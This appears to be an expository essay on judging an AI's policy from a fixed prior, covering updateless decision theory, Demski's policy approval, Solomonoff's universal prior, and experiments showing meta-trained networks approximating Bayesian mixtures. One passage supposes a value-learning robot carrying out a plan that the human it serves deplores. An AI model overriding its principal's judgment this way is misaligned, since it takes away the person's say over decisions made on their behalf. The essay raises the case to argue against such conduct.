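# Pretrained Models as Practical Stand-ins for Universal and Reflective Priors

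## What does it mean to judge an AI's policy from a prior?

A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation it might meet. A prior is a probability distribution over possible worlds, or over possible sequences of data, that someone holds before seeing the evidence. The policy's expected value under the prior is the average of how well things go in each possible world if the agent follows the policy, weighted by that world's prior probability. Some researchers in decision theory and AI safety propose to judge an AI system's behaviour this way, with an overseer approving or rejecting policies from one fixed prior that the system's later observations do not change.

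The judgment depends heavily on which prior is used. The best-known ideal is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It gives some weight to every data source that a computer program could imitate. Reflective priors, a second ideal, also cover worlds that contain reasoners using the same prior. Nobody can compute either one, but people can run pretrained models, which are neural networks that have learned to predict text or other sequences from very large amounts of data. There are mathematical reasons to regard these models as rough approximations of the universal prior.

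### A bet that looks good only beforehand

The standard example of why someone might judge from a prior when more recent beliefs are available comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being who predicts decisions reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has come up tails.

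Consider the policy of paying when asked. Before the toss its expected value in dollars is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-100)+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10{,}000=+4{,}950,$$

while the policy of refusing is worth nothing on either branch. After tails, with all the probability on the losing side, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. The agent's taste for money is the same in both calculations. Only the distribution used for the averaging has changed.

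Nesov sets up the problem so that neither an earlier contract nor concern for reputation gives the agent a reason to pay. The agent did not know about the game in advance, so it could not have signed a contract, and Omega never comes back.

*Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if it would commit early to one choice but make another in the moment. Both leading decision theories have this problem. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent performing it. An evidential agent agrees to pay if asked before the coin toss, but refuses if asked afterwards. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes. A causal agent also changes its choice, provided that it is offered the chance to commit before Omega scans it to make a prediction.

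Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), removes the conflict by having the agent pick a policy from its prior and stick to it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the later version of the procedure as

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E),\qquad f^{*}=\arg\max_{f}EU(f).$$

Here *f* is a mapping from every possible input to an output, *E* is a possible course of events, *M(f,E)* is the probability of those events if the agent implements *f*, and *U(E)* is their utility. The agent calculates expected utility once, before it receives any input. When it then receives input *X*, it returns *f\*(X)*.

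The maximisation runs over whole mappings because agents that choose each act separately can fail to coordinate with themselves. Dai's first version had this problem, since it chose each act by its expected utility under the prior. In LessWrong's example, an agent sees how a coin landed and picks either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have picked differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that compares complete policies takes $20 whichever way the coin lands, while one that chooses act by act may take $10 if its prior happens to predict that it would pick $10 after the other result.

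Many people still balk at paying Omega, and they have some philosophical support. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. This defence seems to cover an agent who refuses to pay Omega, but Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) suggests rejecting it. The dispute matters less for AI design, because someone who approves an AI's policy before deployment is choosing before the coin toss. At that point, the relevant number is the +$4,950 expected value of a policy of paying, whatever one thinks the loser of the toss ought to do. A commenter on Dai's post reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, that an AI will pay if it does what its creator would have wanted when writing the code.

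However, the $4,950 figure depends on the prior in a way that isn't obvious from the story. A commenter on Nesov's post introduced No-mega, an equally trustworthy being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let the prior probability of meeting No-mega be *p*, and of meeting Omega 1 − *p*. Paying then has an expected value of $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000*p*, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 0.33. An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once it meets Omega, but an updateless agent still counts No-mega at its prior probability when it compares policies. The drawback is that a badly chosen weight in the prior can keep affecting decisions after the evidence would have led an ordinary Bayesian to discard the world in question.

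An updateless agent still uses evidence, because its policy maps observations to actions and can respond to any detail in them. In Dai's example, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent announces a probability of red, and it then receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score under the prior is to announce the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Bayesian updating yields the same numbers. Choosing a policy from the prior gives different results from updating first when what the agent would do in one branch affects what it gets in another.

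### Whose prior?

Dai's agent uses its own prior, but Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in *Policy Alignment* (2018) that an AI meant to help a human should use the human's prior. Demski first called this idea policy approval and later renamed it policy alignment at Dai's suggestion.

The setting is deliberately idealised. A robot wants to help a perfectly rational human who has a probability function $P_H$ and a utility function $U_H$. The robot is in an epistemic state $e$, which is everything it has seen and concluded so far, and it can take actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$. What the human would like the robot to do is

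$$R(e)=\arg\max_{a_i}\sum_{s\in S}P_H\big(s\mid R(e)=a_i\big)\,U_H(s),$$

where $S$ is the set of complete world-states and "$R(e)=a_i$" is the proposition that the robot takes action $a_i$ when in state $e$. The human need not know what the robot knows. The conditional probability concerns a rule, "in a state like that, do this", and the human can have a view on the rule without ever being in the state.

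The usual alternative is value learning, in which the robot learns $U_H$ and maximises it using its own probabilities $P_R$. Policy approval uses the same formula with the human's probabilities $P_H$ in place of $P_R$. Demski motivates this change by analogy with updateless decision theory. An agent's later self can reach decisions that its earlier self would have deplored, so updateless decision theory has the agent act on the earlier self's judgment. Likewise, a robot using its own probabilities can reach decisions that the human would deplore, so policy approval has it act on the human's judgment instead.

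Disagreements are easy to construct when the two priors differ, for instance by letting Omega bet on a digit of pi that the robot has memorised and the human has not. A simpler case is a plan that looks excellent to the robot on all its evidence but terrible to the human, with no time to test who is right. The value learner carries out the plan, but the policy-approval agent does not. Demski concedes that a sensible value learner might have set up safeguards long before this point, since people want a say in large decisions, but a value learner that does face this choice still acts against the wishes of the person it is meant to serve.

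A commenter objected that if an AI knows the winning lottery numbers but has no opportunity to explain how, it should buy the ticket whatever its owner believes about lottery tickets. Demski answers by judging rules instead of single acts. If the owner thinks the AI is well calibrated about lotteries, they will approve of the rule "buy when you are confident of the numbers", and the AI buys the ticket. If they think it is prone to delusions about lotteries, they will reject the rule and the AI abstains, which loses them a fortune if the AI was right. The commenter was not persuaded that alignment should mean this. The two disagree because Demski wants an AI that humans have good reason to trust, which excludes one that is right for reasons nobody can check.

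Such an AI can do better than its owner in two ways. It may have far more computing power to search for plans that score well under the owner's probabilities and utilities. And if the owner trusts the beliefs of some algorithm $P'$ more than their own, the AI can maximise expected utility under $P'$, because the owner would prefer that.

The robot still needs its own beliefs to estimate $P_H$ and $U_H$, and those estimates may be wrong. Demski considers this the milder danger. A policy-approval agent drops a plan if it knows people would strongly object, whereas a value learner with the same knowledge may go ahead.

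### Why choices do not reveal the prior

The formula does not require the robot to work out which part of a human's preferences is belief and which is desire. This is an advantage because the robot could not distinguish the two from choices alone. An agent who ignores some possibility may think it very unlikely, or may hardly care what happens if it is true, and would behave the same way in either case.

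The exact result goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given the proposition. Bolker proved that preferences meeting certain conditions fit this scheme. But two probability functions can represent the same preferences while disagreeing even about which of two propositions is more probable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains.

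Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* shows why geometrically. It represents each event as an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is the event's probability *P* and whose vertical coordinate is *Q*, the probability times the event's expected utility. The arrow's slope, *Q/P*, is therefore the expected utility. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes every probability and utility, but steeper arrows stay steeper as long as none swings past the vertical, so the ranking of events and every choice stay the same.

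In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork is equally likely to be in Left World or Right World. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The traveller starts out equally likely to take either path. Rotating by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one gives the following.

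| Event | Probability | Utility | Probability after rotation | Utility after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left | 0.25 | +1.00 | 0.11 | +3.73 |
| Left World, go right | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, go left | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Right World, go right | 0.25 | +0.50 | 0.18 | +1.51 |
| Go left, overall | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.43 | +0.97 |
| Go right, overall | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.57 | +0.29 |

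Going left is the better choice in both versions. But the second traveller holds a very odd belief, namely that setting off to the left is evidence of being in Right World, and no amount of watching the choice at the fork would expose it. (Demski's post puts the rotated gap between the two paths in Right World at 0.9. It should be about 1.45, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Stronger axioms from the statistician Leonard Savage do single out one probability function, partly by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in whatever state it occurs. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that behaviour cannot confirm this assumption. Without it, one can double the probability of a state, halve the utility of every outcome in that state, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one, all without changing any choice. The better remedy is probably to use evidence about belief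 itself. The philosopher James Joyce, for example, restores uniqueness by adding conditions on which propositions the agent finds more likely than others.

Demski's formula gives the same answer for every equivalent pair of probabilities and utilities, but the probabilities and utilities must come from the same pair. If an overseer multiplies utilities inferred from human choices by probabilities from a different source, the result may not reflect anybody's preferences. Anyone who replaces the human probabilities $P_H$ therefore also needs a utility function that fits the new probabilities.

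### Are human beliefs good enough?

The most natural worry about policy approval is that people know little and reason badly. It seems perverse to build a powerful AI and then make it rely on their beliefs.

Demski thinks that this objection is partly right, but a good part of it rests on a misunderstanding. As the urn example shows, an agent choosing policies from a fixed prior behaves, most of the time, as if it had updated on all its evidence. The human's prior only has to be right about how to learn, and Demski asks whether the critic doubts that people can learn almost anything eventually. If they can, the policy they approve will include that learning. For example, people who trust the output of certain machine learning algorithms more than their own judgement will approve of an AI that runs those algorithms and acts on the output.

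The other part of the worry still applies, because real people do not have a coherent probability function. The AI would have to decide which of their apparent beliefs are genuine and which are mistakes, so policy approval has the same problem with beliefs that value learning has with desires.

Dai objected more strongly in the comments, saying that he was very confused about what the right prior is and saw perhaps nothing in $P_H$ that an AI should adopt uncritically. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, a smarter AI should find the correct ones, but if they measure how much a person cares about each world, the AI should use that person's own. Demski replied that someone so aware of their confusion expects, under their prior, to change their beliefs a great deal in response to good philosophical arguments, and that a policy chosen from that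 prior might well devote a lot of computing power to looking for such arguments. But Demski accepted the proposal only as far as updateless decision theory itself, "which is not entirely", and saw no clear reason to lock in any particular state of belief forever.

That exchange suggests using something better than a person's current beliefs. One might want the overseer's considered prior, meaning the beliefs the overseer would hold after long and careful reflection. Nobody has written that prior down either, but there is a mathematical theory of what a very open-minded prior looks like.

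### The universal prior

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main definitions of the theory, which concerns predictors of sequences. A predictor $\rho$ assigns probabilities to the next symbol given the symbols so far, and multiplying the probabilities of the symbols that occur gives a probability $\rho(x)$ for the whole sequence $x$. Its log loss on the sequence is $-\log_2\rho(x)$, so a sequence given probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compression program whose output is as long as the log loss, to within a small constant, so predictors with lower loss compress the sequence into fewer bits.

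When a source $\mu$ generates the data and $\rho$ does the predicting, the expected extra loss from using $\rho$ in place of $\mu$ is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$D_{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_x\mu(x)\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{\rho(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose now that the source is unknown, but belongs to a list of candidates $\mathcal{M}$, and that each candidate $\mu$ has a prior weight $w(\mu)$, with the weights summing to one. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average

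$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\mu)\,\mu(x).$$

Predicting with $\xi$ amounts to Bayesian updating, because each candidate's weight rises or falls according to how well it predicted the symbols so far. For example, suppose $\xi$ mixes a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, each with a starting weight of 1/2. After three heads in a row, the biased coin's weight is about 0.85, and $\xi$ gives the next head a probability of about 0.84.

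Not knowing the source has a cost, and the cost has a ceiling. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. In particular $\xi(x)\ge w(\mu^*)\,\mu^*(x)$ for the true source $\mu^*$, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu^*(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w(\mu^*)}.$$

The extra loss, or regret, never exceeds $\log_2(1/w(\mu^*))$ bits, however long the sequence runs. In the coin example the bound is one bit, and three heads use up about 0.77 of it. With a million candidates of equal weight, the bound is about 20 bits. The average regret per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows, so a mixture can include a huge number of candidates. But if it leaves out the true one, that candidate's weight is zero and there is no bound on the regret.

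Solomonoff's idea was to include everything a computer could produce, using a measure of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity. For a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program, the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million typical coin flips have a complexity of about a million because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. Choosing a different $U$ changes $K$ by at most a constant, though for short strings the constant can be large enough to matter.

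The Solomonoff prior then gives a sequence $x$ the probability

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. One can picture feeding the computer a random program, one fair coin flip per bit, in which case $M(x)$ is the chance that the output starts with $x$. Each additional bit of program halves the weight, so short programs dominate, but every program that fits the data counts for something.

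$M$ is also a Bayesian mixture. Its candidates include every computable source $\mu$, each with a weight of roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is about the length of the source's description. The regret bound therefore applies, and limits the predictor's total regret to roughly $K(\mu)$ bits. Because this total is finite, the predictions converge on the right ones whatever computable process generates the data. $M$ is appealing as a standpoint for judging policies because it rules out no computable world in advance. But it also contains no specific information about Earth, and Demski worries that an agent choosing policies from so broad a prior might strike bargains with beings in very strange worlds.

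The more immediate difficulty is that no algorithm computes $M$. Evaluating the sum requires knowing, for each program, whether its output begins with $x$. A program that has run for a very long time without printing anything may be stuck in a loop, or it may be about to print $x$. Deciding which in general would mean solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Running more programs for longer raises the total towards $M(x)$, but even with faster hardware nobody can tell how far there is still to go, because a short program with a lot of weight may not have printed anything yet.

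The overseer's human prior is incoherent, and no machine can evaluate the universal prior. Demski allows for a trusted algorithm $P'$, which could be something in between. A pretrained model might fill this role, since Genewein and colleagues suggest that large pretrained sequence models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff's predictor so far.

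## Does training a network to predict give it a universal prior?

The universal prior cannot be computed, but it is easy to sample from a closely related distribution by generating random programs, running each for a limited time, and recording its output. Under ideal conditions, a neural network trained to predict these outputs learns the same probabilities as the process that generated them. This is the main theoretical reason to regard pretrained networks as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. The argument depends on a result about meta-training, in which one network is trained on data from many sources so that it learns to infer the current source from context.

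### Why the best predictor is a Bayesian mixture

Pedro Ortega and colleagues derived the result in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a source $\tau$ at random from a fixed distribution $\psi$, known as the task distribution.
2. Generate a sequence $x$ of $n$ symbols from that source.
3. Reset the network's memory, have it predict the sequence one symbol at a time, and adjust its weights to reduce the log loss $-\log_2\pi(x)$, where $\pi(x)$ is the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

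The network sees the symbols but never learns which source produced them. Averaged over the random choices in the first two steps, the loss of a predictor $\pi$ is

$$L(\pi)=\sum_\tau\psi(\tau)\sum_x\tau(x)\,\big[-\log_2\pi(x)\big].$$

The term in brackets depends on the sequence but not on the source, so one can do the sum over sources first. That sum, $\sum_\tau\psi(\tau)\,\tau(x)$, is a Bayesian mixture $\xi(x)$ whose prior weights are the probabilities in the task distribution. The loss therefore becomes

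$$L(\pi)=-\sum_x\xi(x)\log_2\pi(x)=H(\xi)+D_{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\pi).$$

Here $H(\xi)$ is the entropy of the mixture. Even a perfect predictor has this loss because the data are partly random, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence is zero for $\xi$ and positive for every other predictor, so the Bayesian mixture is the only predictor that reaches the minimum loss. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives this proof.

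For the next symbol, the optimal prediction is

$$\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\tau\psi(\tau\mid x_{<t})\;\tau(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols so far and $\psi(\tau\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of each source after Bayesian updating on them. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network. The weights stay fixed after training, so all of the updating has to happen in the network's memory, which is either an internal state or the stretch of text in its context. Genewein and colleagues prove that a network without memory cannot in general learn the mixture, however large it is, because the right weights on the sources depend on what has come before.

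### Coins of unknown bias

Suppose that every source is a coin, and that its chance of landing heads, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. What should a network predict after seeing one head? Coins biased towards heads are more likely to have produced that head, so among all the training sequences that begin with heads, the share that continue with heads is

$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta\,d\theta}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

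If a network gives the second head a probability $q$, its average loss on that toss is $-\tfrac23\log_2 q-\tfrac13\log_2(1-q)$. The loss is 1 bit if $q$ is 1/2 and about 1.21 bits if $q$ is 0.9. The minimum, about 0.92 bits, is at $q=2/3$, which is the Bayesian answer. The same reasoning gives a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ for heads on the next toss after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses.

After three heads in a row, this network should give another head a probability of 0.80. A network trained on the two coins from the earlier example, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time, should give 0.84. A third network might train on coins whose biases follow Beta(½, ½), a distribution that favours extreme values. Its formula is $(h+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, so it should give 0.875. All three networks could have the same architecture and receive the same three heads as input. Their predictions differ because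 each network's training distribution is its prior, and they were trained on different distributions.

Some evidence suggests that networks do this calculation much as a statistician would. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries an internal state from each symbol to the next, on sequences of ten coin tosses. An exact Bayesian predictor needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails. When the researchers plotted the LSTM's internal states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid that closely resembled a table of those two counts, with heads-then-tails leading to nearly the same place as tails-then-heads.

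*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The meta-trained agents behaved like the Bayes-optimal ones, and their internal structures were similar enough that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

### Where a real network can fall short

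The proof shows which predictor has the lowest loss, but a real network may not learn that predictor. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives two conditions for learning it. Some setting of the network's weights must reproduce the mixture (realizability), and training must fully converge on such a setting. Realizability cannot hold for Solomonoff's prior itself, because a network computes each prediction in finite time and no algorithm computes that prior. A network can at best match a computable approximation.

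The remaining error has a name, the amortization gap. "Amortized" inference is inference whose cost the network pays in advance, during training. Genewein and colleagues, in their 2026 review, define the gap for a given context as

$$\Delta(x_{<t})=D_{KL}\big(\xi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the network with its trained weights $\theta$. They trace it to three causes: the network may be too small to represent the mixture, the training set is a finite sample from the task distribution, and the optimiser may stop at an inferior solution.

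Averaging the gap over the contexts that the mixture generates and summing over all positions in the sequence gives the divergence $D_{KL}(\xi\|\pi_\theta)$ for whole sequences. Li and Teng (2026) point out in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that this equals the network's training loss in excess of $H(\xi)$, so anyone who knows $H(\xi)$ can calculate the total gap from the expected loss. $H(\xi)$ is known in coin problems but not for a mixture over random programs or web pages, where a falling loss curve shows that the gap is shrinking but not how much of it is left.

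A small average gap also need not mean a small error on any particular source. For data from a source $\mu$, the network's expected loss splits into

$$H(\mu)+D_{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\xi)+\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)}\right].$$

The first term is the randomness in the source, and the second is the extra loss from not knowing which source it is, which is at most $\log_2(1/\psi(\mu))$ bits. The third is the network's failure to match the mixture on data from $\mu$. The 2026 review writes this term as a divergence averaged over the mixture, but the average should run over data from $\mu$. The difference matters when $\mu$ is rare, because rare sources contribute little to the training loss. Li and Teng prove that the error on such a source can be far larger than the average gap.

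Even a network with no gap has the limitations of its mixture. For example, the network trained on coins of unknown bias uses only the counts of 0s and 1s. On the sequence 0101010101, its prediction therefore stays close to 1/2 and it loses about one bit per symbol, although the pattern is obvious. Alternation was never among its hypotheses, and more data of this kind will not add it. Genewein and colleagues explain that prompting has the same limit, because a well-chosen prompt can raise the weight of a source only if that source was in the training distribution.

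### Training on random programs

These limits are a reason to make the task distribution as broad as possible. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) does this by using random computer programs as the sources. When a universal machine runs a program made of fair coin flips, its outputs have exactly the Solomonoff probabilities $M(x)$, and sampling from them requires running only one program at a time.

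Some programs never stop, though, so the sampler needs limits. Grau-Moya and colleagues allow programs of at most $L$ bits, run each for at most $s$ steps, and cut off its output at $n$ symbols. This gives a computable version of the prior,

$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U^s$ is the universal machine stopped after $s$ steps, and any $x$ longer than $n$ symbols gets probability zero. As the number of samples grows, the frequencies in the sample converge on $M_{s,L,n}$. As the three limits rise, $M_{s,L,n}$ increases towards $M$. One can therefore raise the limits gradually while collecting data, and in the long run the data will follow Solomonoff's prior.

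Some programs print a few symbols and then nothing more, so Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, whereas a network's always add up to one. Counting the loss only on symbols that a program printed solves this problem. It trains the network towards a rescaled version of the prior, which still converges on the right predictions for any computable source.

A sufficiently expressive network, perfectly trained, would therefore converge on Solomonoff's predictor as the limits rise. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about capacity and learning unrealistic, and say the conclusion follows from them tautologically. The theory specifies the target, but experiments are needed to show how close a given network gets to it.

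The experiments used a universal machine with seven instructions and an output alphabet of 17 symbols. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and at most 256 symbols of its output were kept. Programs made of uniformly random instructions tend to print little of interest. Sampling the instructions from a better distribution raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

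Does such tinkering destroy universality? Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that it usually does not. Let $Q$ be the new distribution over programs, and let

$$M_U^Q(x)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x*}Q(q)$$

be the resulting distribution over outputs. The theorem requires $Q$ to be a computable probability measure that gives every finite program beginning a positive probability. It also requires the probability of any particular program beginning to shrink to zero as the beginning gets longer. Under these conditions there is another universal machine $V$ whose ordinary Solomonoff prior is exactly the same as $M_U^Q$.

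The idea of the proof is to build $V$ by placing a decoder in front of the old machine. Just as arithmetic coding can compress data from $Q$ into what look like fair coin flips, it can also turn fair coin flips into programs with distribution $Q$. Feeding coin flips to $V$ is then the same as feeding programs from $Q$ to $U$, so the outputs have the same distribution. Since every program can still occur, $V$ can still run anything. The condition about shrinking probabilities is there so that the supply of randomness never runs out. (The 2026 review describes this as a requirement of finite entropy, but the original proof needs the entropy to be infinite.)

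Favouring certain programs amounts to switching to a programming language in which those programs are short. This helps anyone who wants a universal prior that also encodes some information about the human world. Genewein and colleagues use the theorem to justify training large language models, arguing that a vast collection of code, mathematics and literature is like a sample from a heavily biased but approximately universal distribution.

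The theorem does not strictly apply to that case, because it requires every possible program to have a positive probability, and nobody has shown that the processes behind human writing meet this condition. The review acknowledges that even very large collections of human data do not cover the outputs of all computable programs. For language models, the theorem is therefore best treated as an analogy, and evidence of their generality has to come from measurements, such as how well they compress unfamiliar kinds of data.

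### The choice of machine

The theorem also shows that calling a prior "universal" tells us little about it. Almost any distribution over programs yields a universal prior for some machine, so two universal priors can assign very different probabilities to the same short piece of data.

The usual reply is that the difference is bounded. If machine $U$ can imitate machine $V$ using a translation program $c$ bits long, then $M_U(x)\ge 2^{-c}M_V(x)$ for every sequence $x$, so the total log loss of $M_U$ exceeds that of $M_V$ by at most $c$ bits. If $c$ is 1,000, this is negligible over a billion symbols of data, but the choice of machine can easily outweigh 50 bits of evidence.

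For example, suppose a sequence begins with ten zeros. In most programming languages, "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones forever", so a reasoner with the corresponding prior expects another zero. But one can design a universal language in which the second program is a single instruction and the first is long, and a reasoner with that language's prior expects a one. The definition of a universal machine allows this language, and Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice of language can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

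Young's suggestion is to let data choose the machine. Instead of one universal machine, start with a distribution $\mathcal{H}$ over all of them and predict with

$$P_{\mathcal{H}}(x)=\sum_i\mathcal{H}(U_i)\,P_{U_i}(x),$$

where $P_{U_i}$ is the Solomonoff prior for machine $U_i$. Each sequence in a training set then shifts weight towards the machines that gave it a high probability. Young proves that the average excess error per sequence falls to zero as the training set grows. This is an attractive idealisation of pretraining, in which a corpus gradually selects a language that suits it. But Young also proves that a mixture of this kind is always equal to an ordinary Solomonoff prior for some machine. The initial choice of $\mathcal{H}$ is therefore still a choice of machine, and what reduces its influence is the quantity of data.

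Two standard defenses of Solomonoff's prior are each reasonable but do not work together. The first is that the arbitrary choice of machine stops mattering, because all Solomonoff priors come to agree given enough data. The second is that although nobody can compute the prior, people can use computable approximations to it. The two conflict because the guarantee of eventual agreement does not carry over to the approximations.

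The reason goes back to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor of binary sequences, such as a trained network, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the predictor rates more likely. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor and flipping its prediction at each step. Yet the predictor assigns each bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it assigns the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ and never learns the pattern. Every computable prior therefore gives zero probability to some computable sequence.

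One approximation may give zero probability to a sequence that another considers possible, and then the theorem that guarantees convergence between exact Solomonoff priors no longer applies to them. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that the prior that allows the sequence must then give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would assume more about the world than that it is computable, and Solomonoff's prior was attractive because it needed no such assumption.

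For a real network, Putnam's sequence is a less serious problem than it first appears. A program that generates the sequence has to contain a copy of the network, which takes about 160 million bits if the network has ten million weights of 16 bits each. The regret bound therefore guarantees Solomonoff's predictor an advantage only after about 160 million symbols. Anyone is also unlikely to meet such a sequence by accident. The more practical lesson is that people who train networks on different data cannot assume their networks will eventually agree.

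Even exact convergence would be of limited help in judging policies, because it concerns predictions made after a great deal of evidence, whereas an updateless agent keeps using its initial weights. In the example of Omega and No-mega, the agent should pay if the prior probability of meeting No-mega is below about 0.33 and refuse if it is higher. Two universal priors might put that probability at 0.1 and 0.5, which would lead to opposite policies, and no later observation would resolve the disagreement. An overseer who judges policies by a universal prior therefore has to defend the choice of machine on its merits, or the choice of training data if using a trained network instead.

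### How closely do networks match the exact answer?

Researchers can measure the amortization gap directly only when they can compute the exact mixture. Coin flips are the easiest case. In 2023, Genewein and colleagues studied a harder one, in which someone swaps the coin for another at unannounced times. A good predictor has to estimate the current coin's bias while considering every time a swap might have happened.

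In the main version, there is a 50% chance of a swap halfway through the sequence, then a 50% chance of another halfway through each half, and so on. The number of possible swap patterns grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, but the Partition Tree Weighting algorithm averages over them efficiently and gives the exact Bayesian predictions. The researchers trained several kinds of network on sequences of 256 flips, including LSTMs, which carry a single state forward, and Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, which look back over the whole context.

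The best networks almost matched the exact algorithm. The 2026 review reports a difference in total log loss of around 0.01 nats for a whole sequence, which means the network gives a typical sequence of 256 flips a probability about 1% lower than the exact mixture does. Some training runs did worse, and simple recurrent networks had a slightly larger error even at their best. With a second pattern of swaps, every network in every run matched the exact algorithm for that pattern almost perfectly.

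The researchers also tested the networks on patterns of swaps absent from their training. An exact Bayesian with the wrong prior makes predictable mistakes on such patterns. The networks trained on the second pattern made very similar mistakes and performed about as badly as the exact algorithm for that pattern, which is good evidence that they had acquired the prior rather than a general skill at noticing changes. Networks trained on the first pattern were slightly more robust than Partition Tree Weighting, but the better ones seemed to lose that advantage as they came closer to matching it.

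Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested networks on a richer family of sources, in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and the number of bits that matter varies. For example, a source might use one coin when the last two bits were 11, another when they were 01, and a third when the last bit was 0. Context Tree Weighting computes the exact mixture over all such sources up to a chosen depth, which was 24 in the tests. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits, the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched its performance, while smaller versions did worse. All of these networks were tiny by current standards (the largest Transformer had six layers), but they trained on a lot of data for their size, with 128 sequences in each of 500,000 steps.

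The evidence is weaker for random programs, the case that matters most for universality. There is no exact answer to compare with, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. They took the program that had produced each output, removed any obviously useless instructions, and calculated the loss from the prior probability of what remained. All the networks beat this bound, and larger ones generally did better. Beating it is not trivial, because the networks never saw the programs. But Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the bound as rather loose, and the ideal predictor would beat it too, since it adds up the probabilities of all the programs that print the same output. The result therefore shows that the networks found a good deal of structure in the data, but not how close they came to the ideal predictor. Outputs of longer programs were harder to predict,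 as expected from a predictor that favours simplicity.

If training on random programs produces a broadly capable predictor, it should also help with data from other sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on the variable-length Markov sources from the previous test. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the Markov sources. However, the baseline was weak, a predictor that guesses uniformly at random, and the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense.

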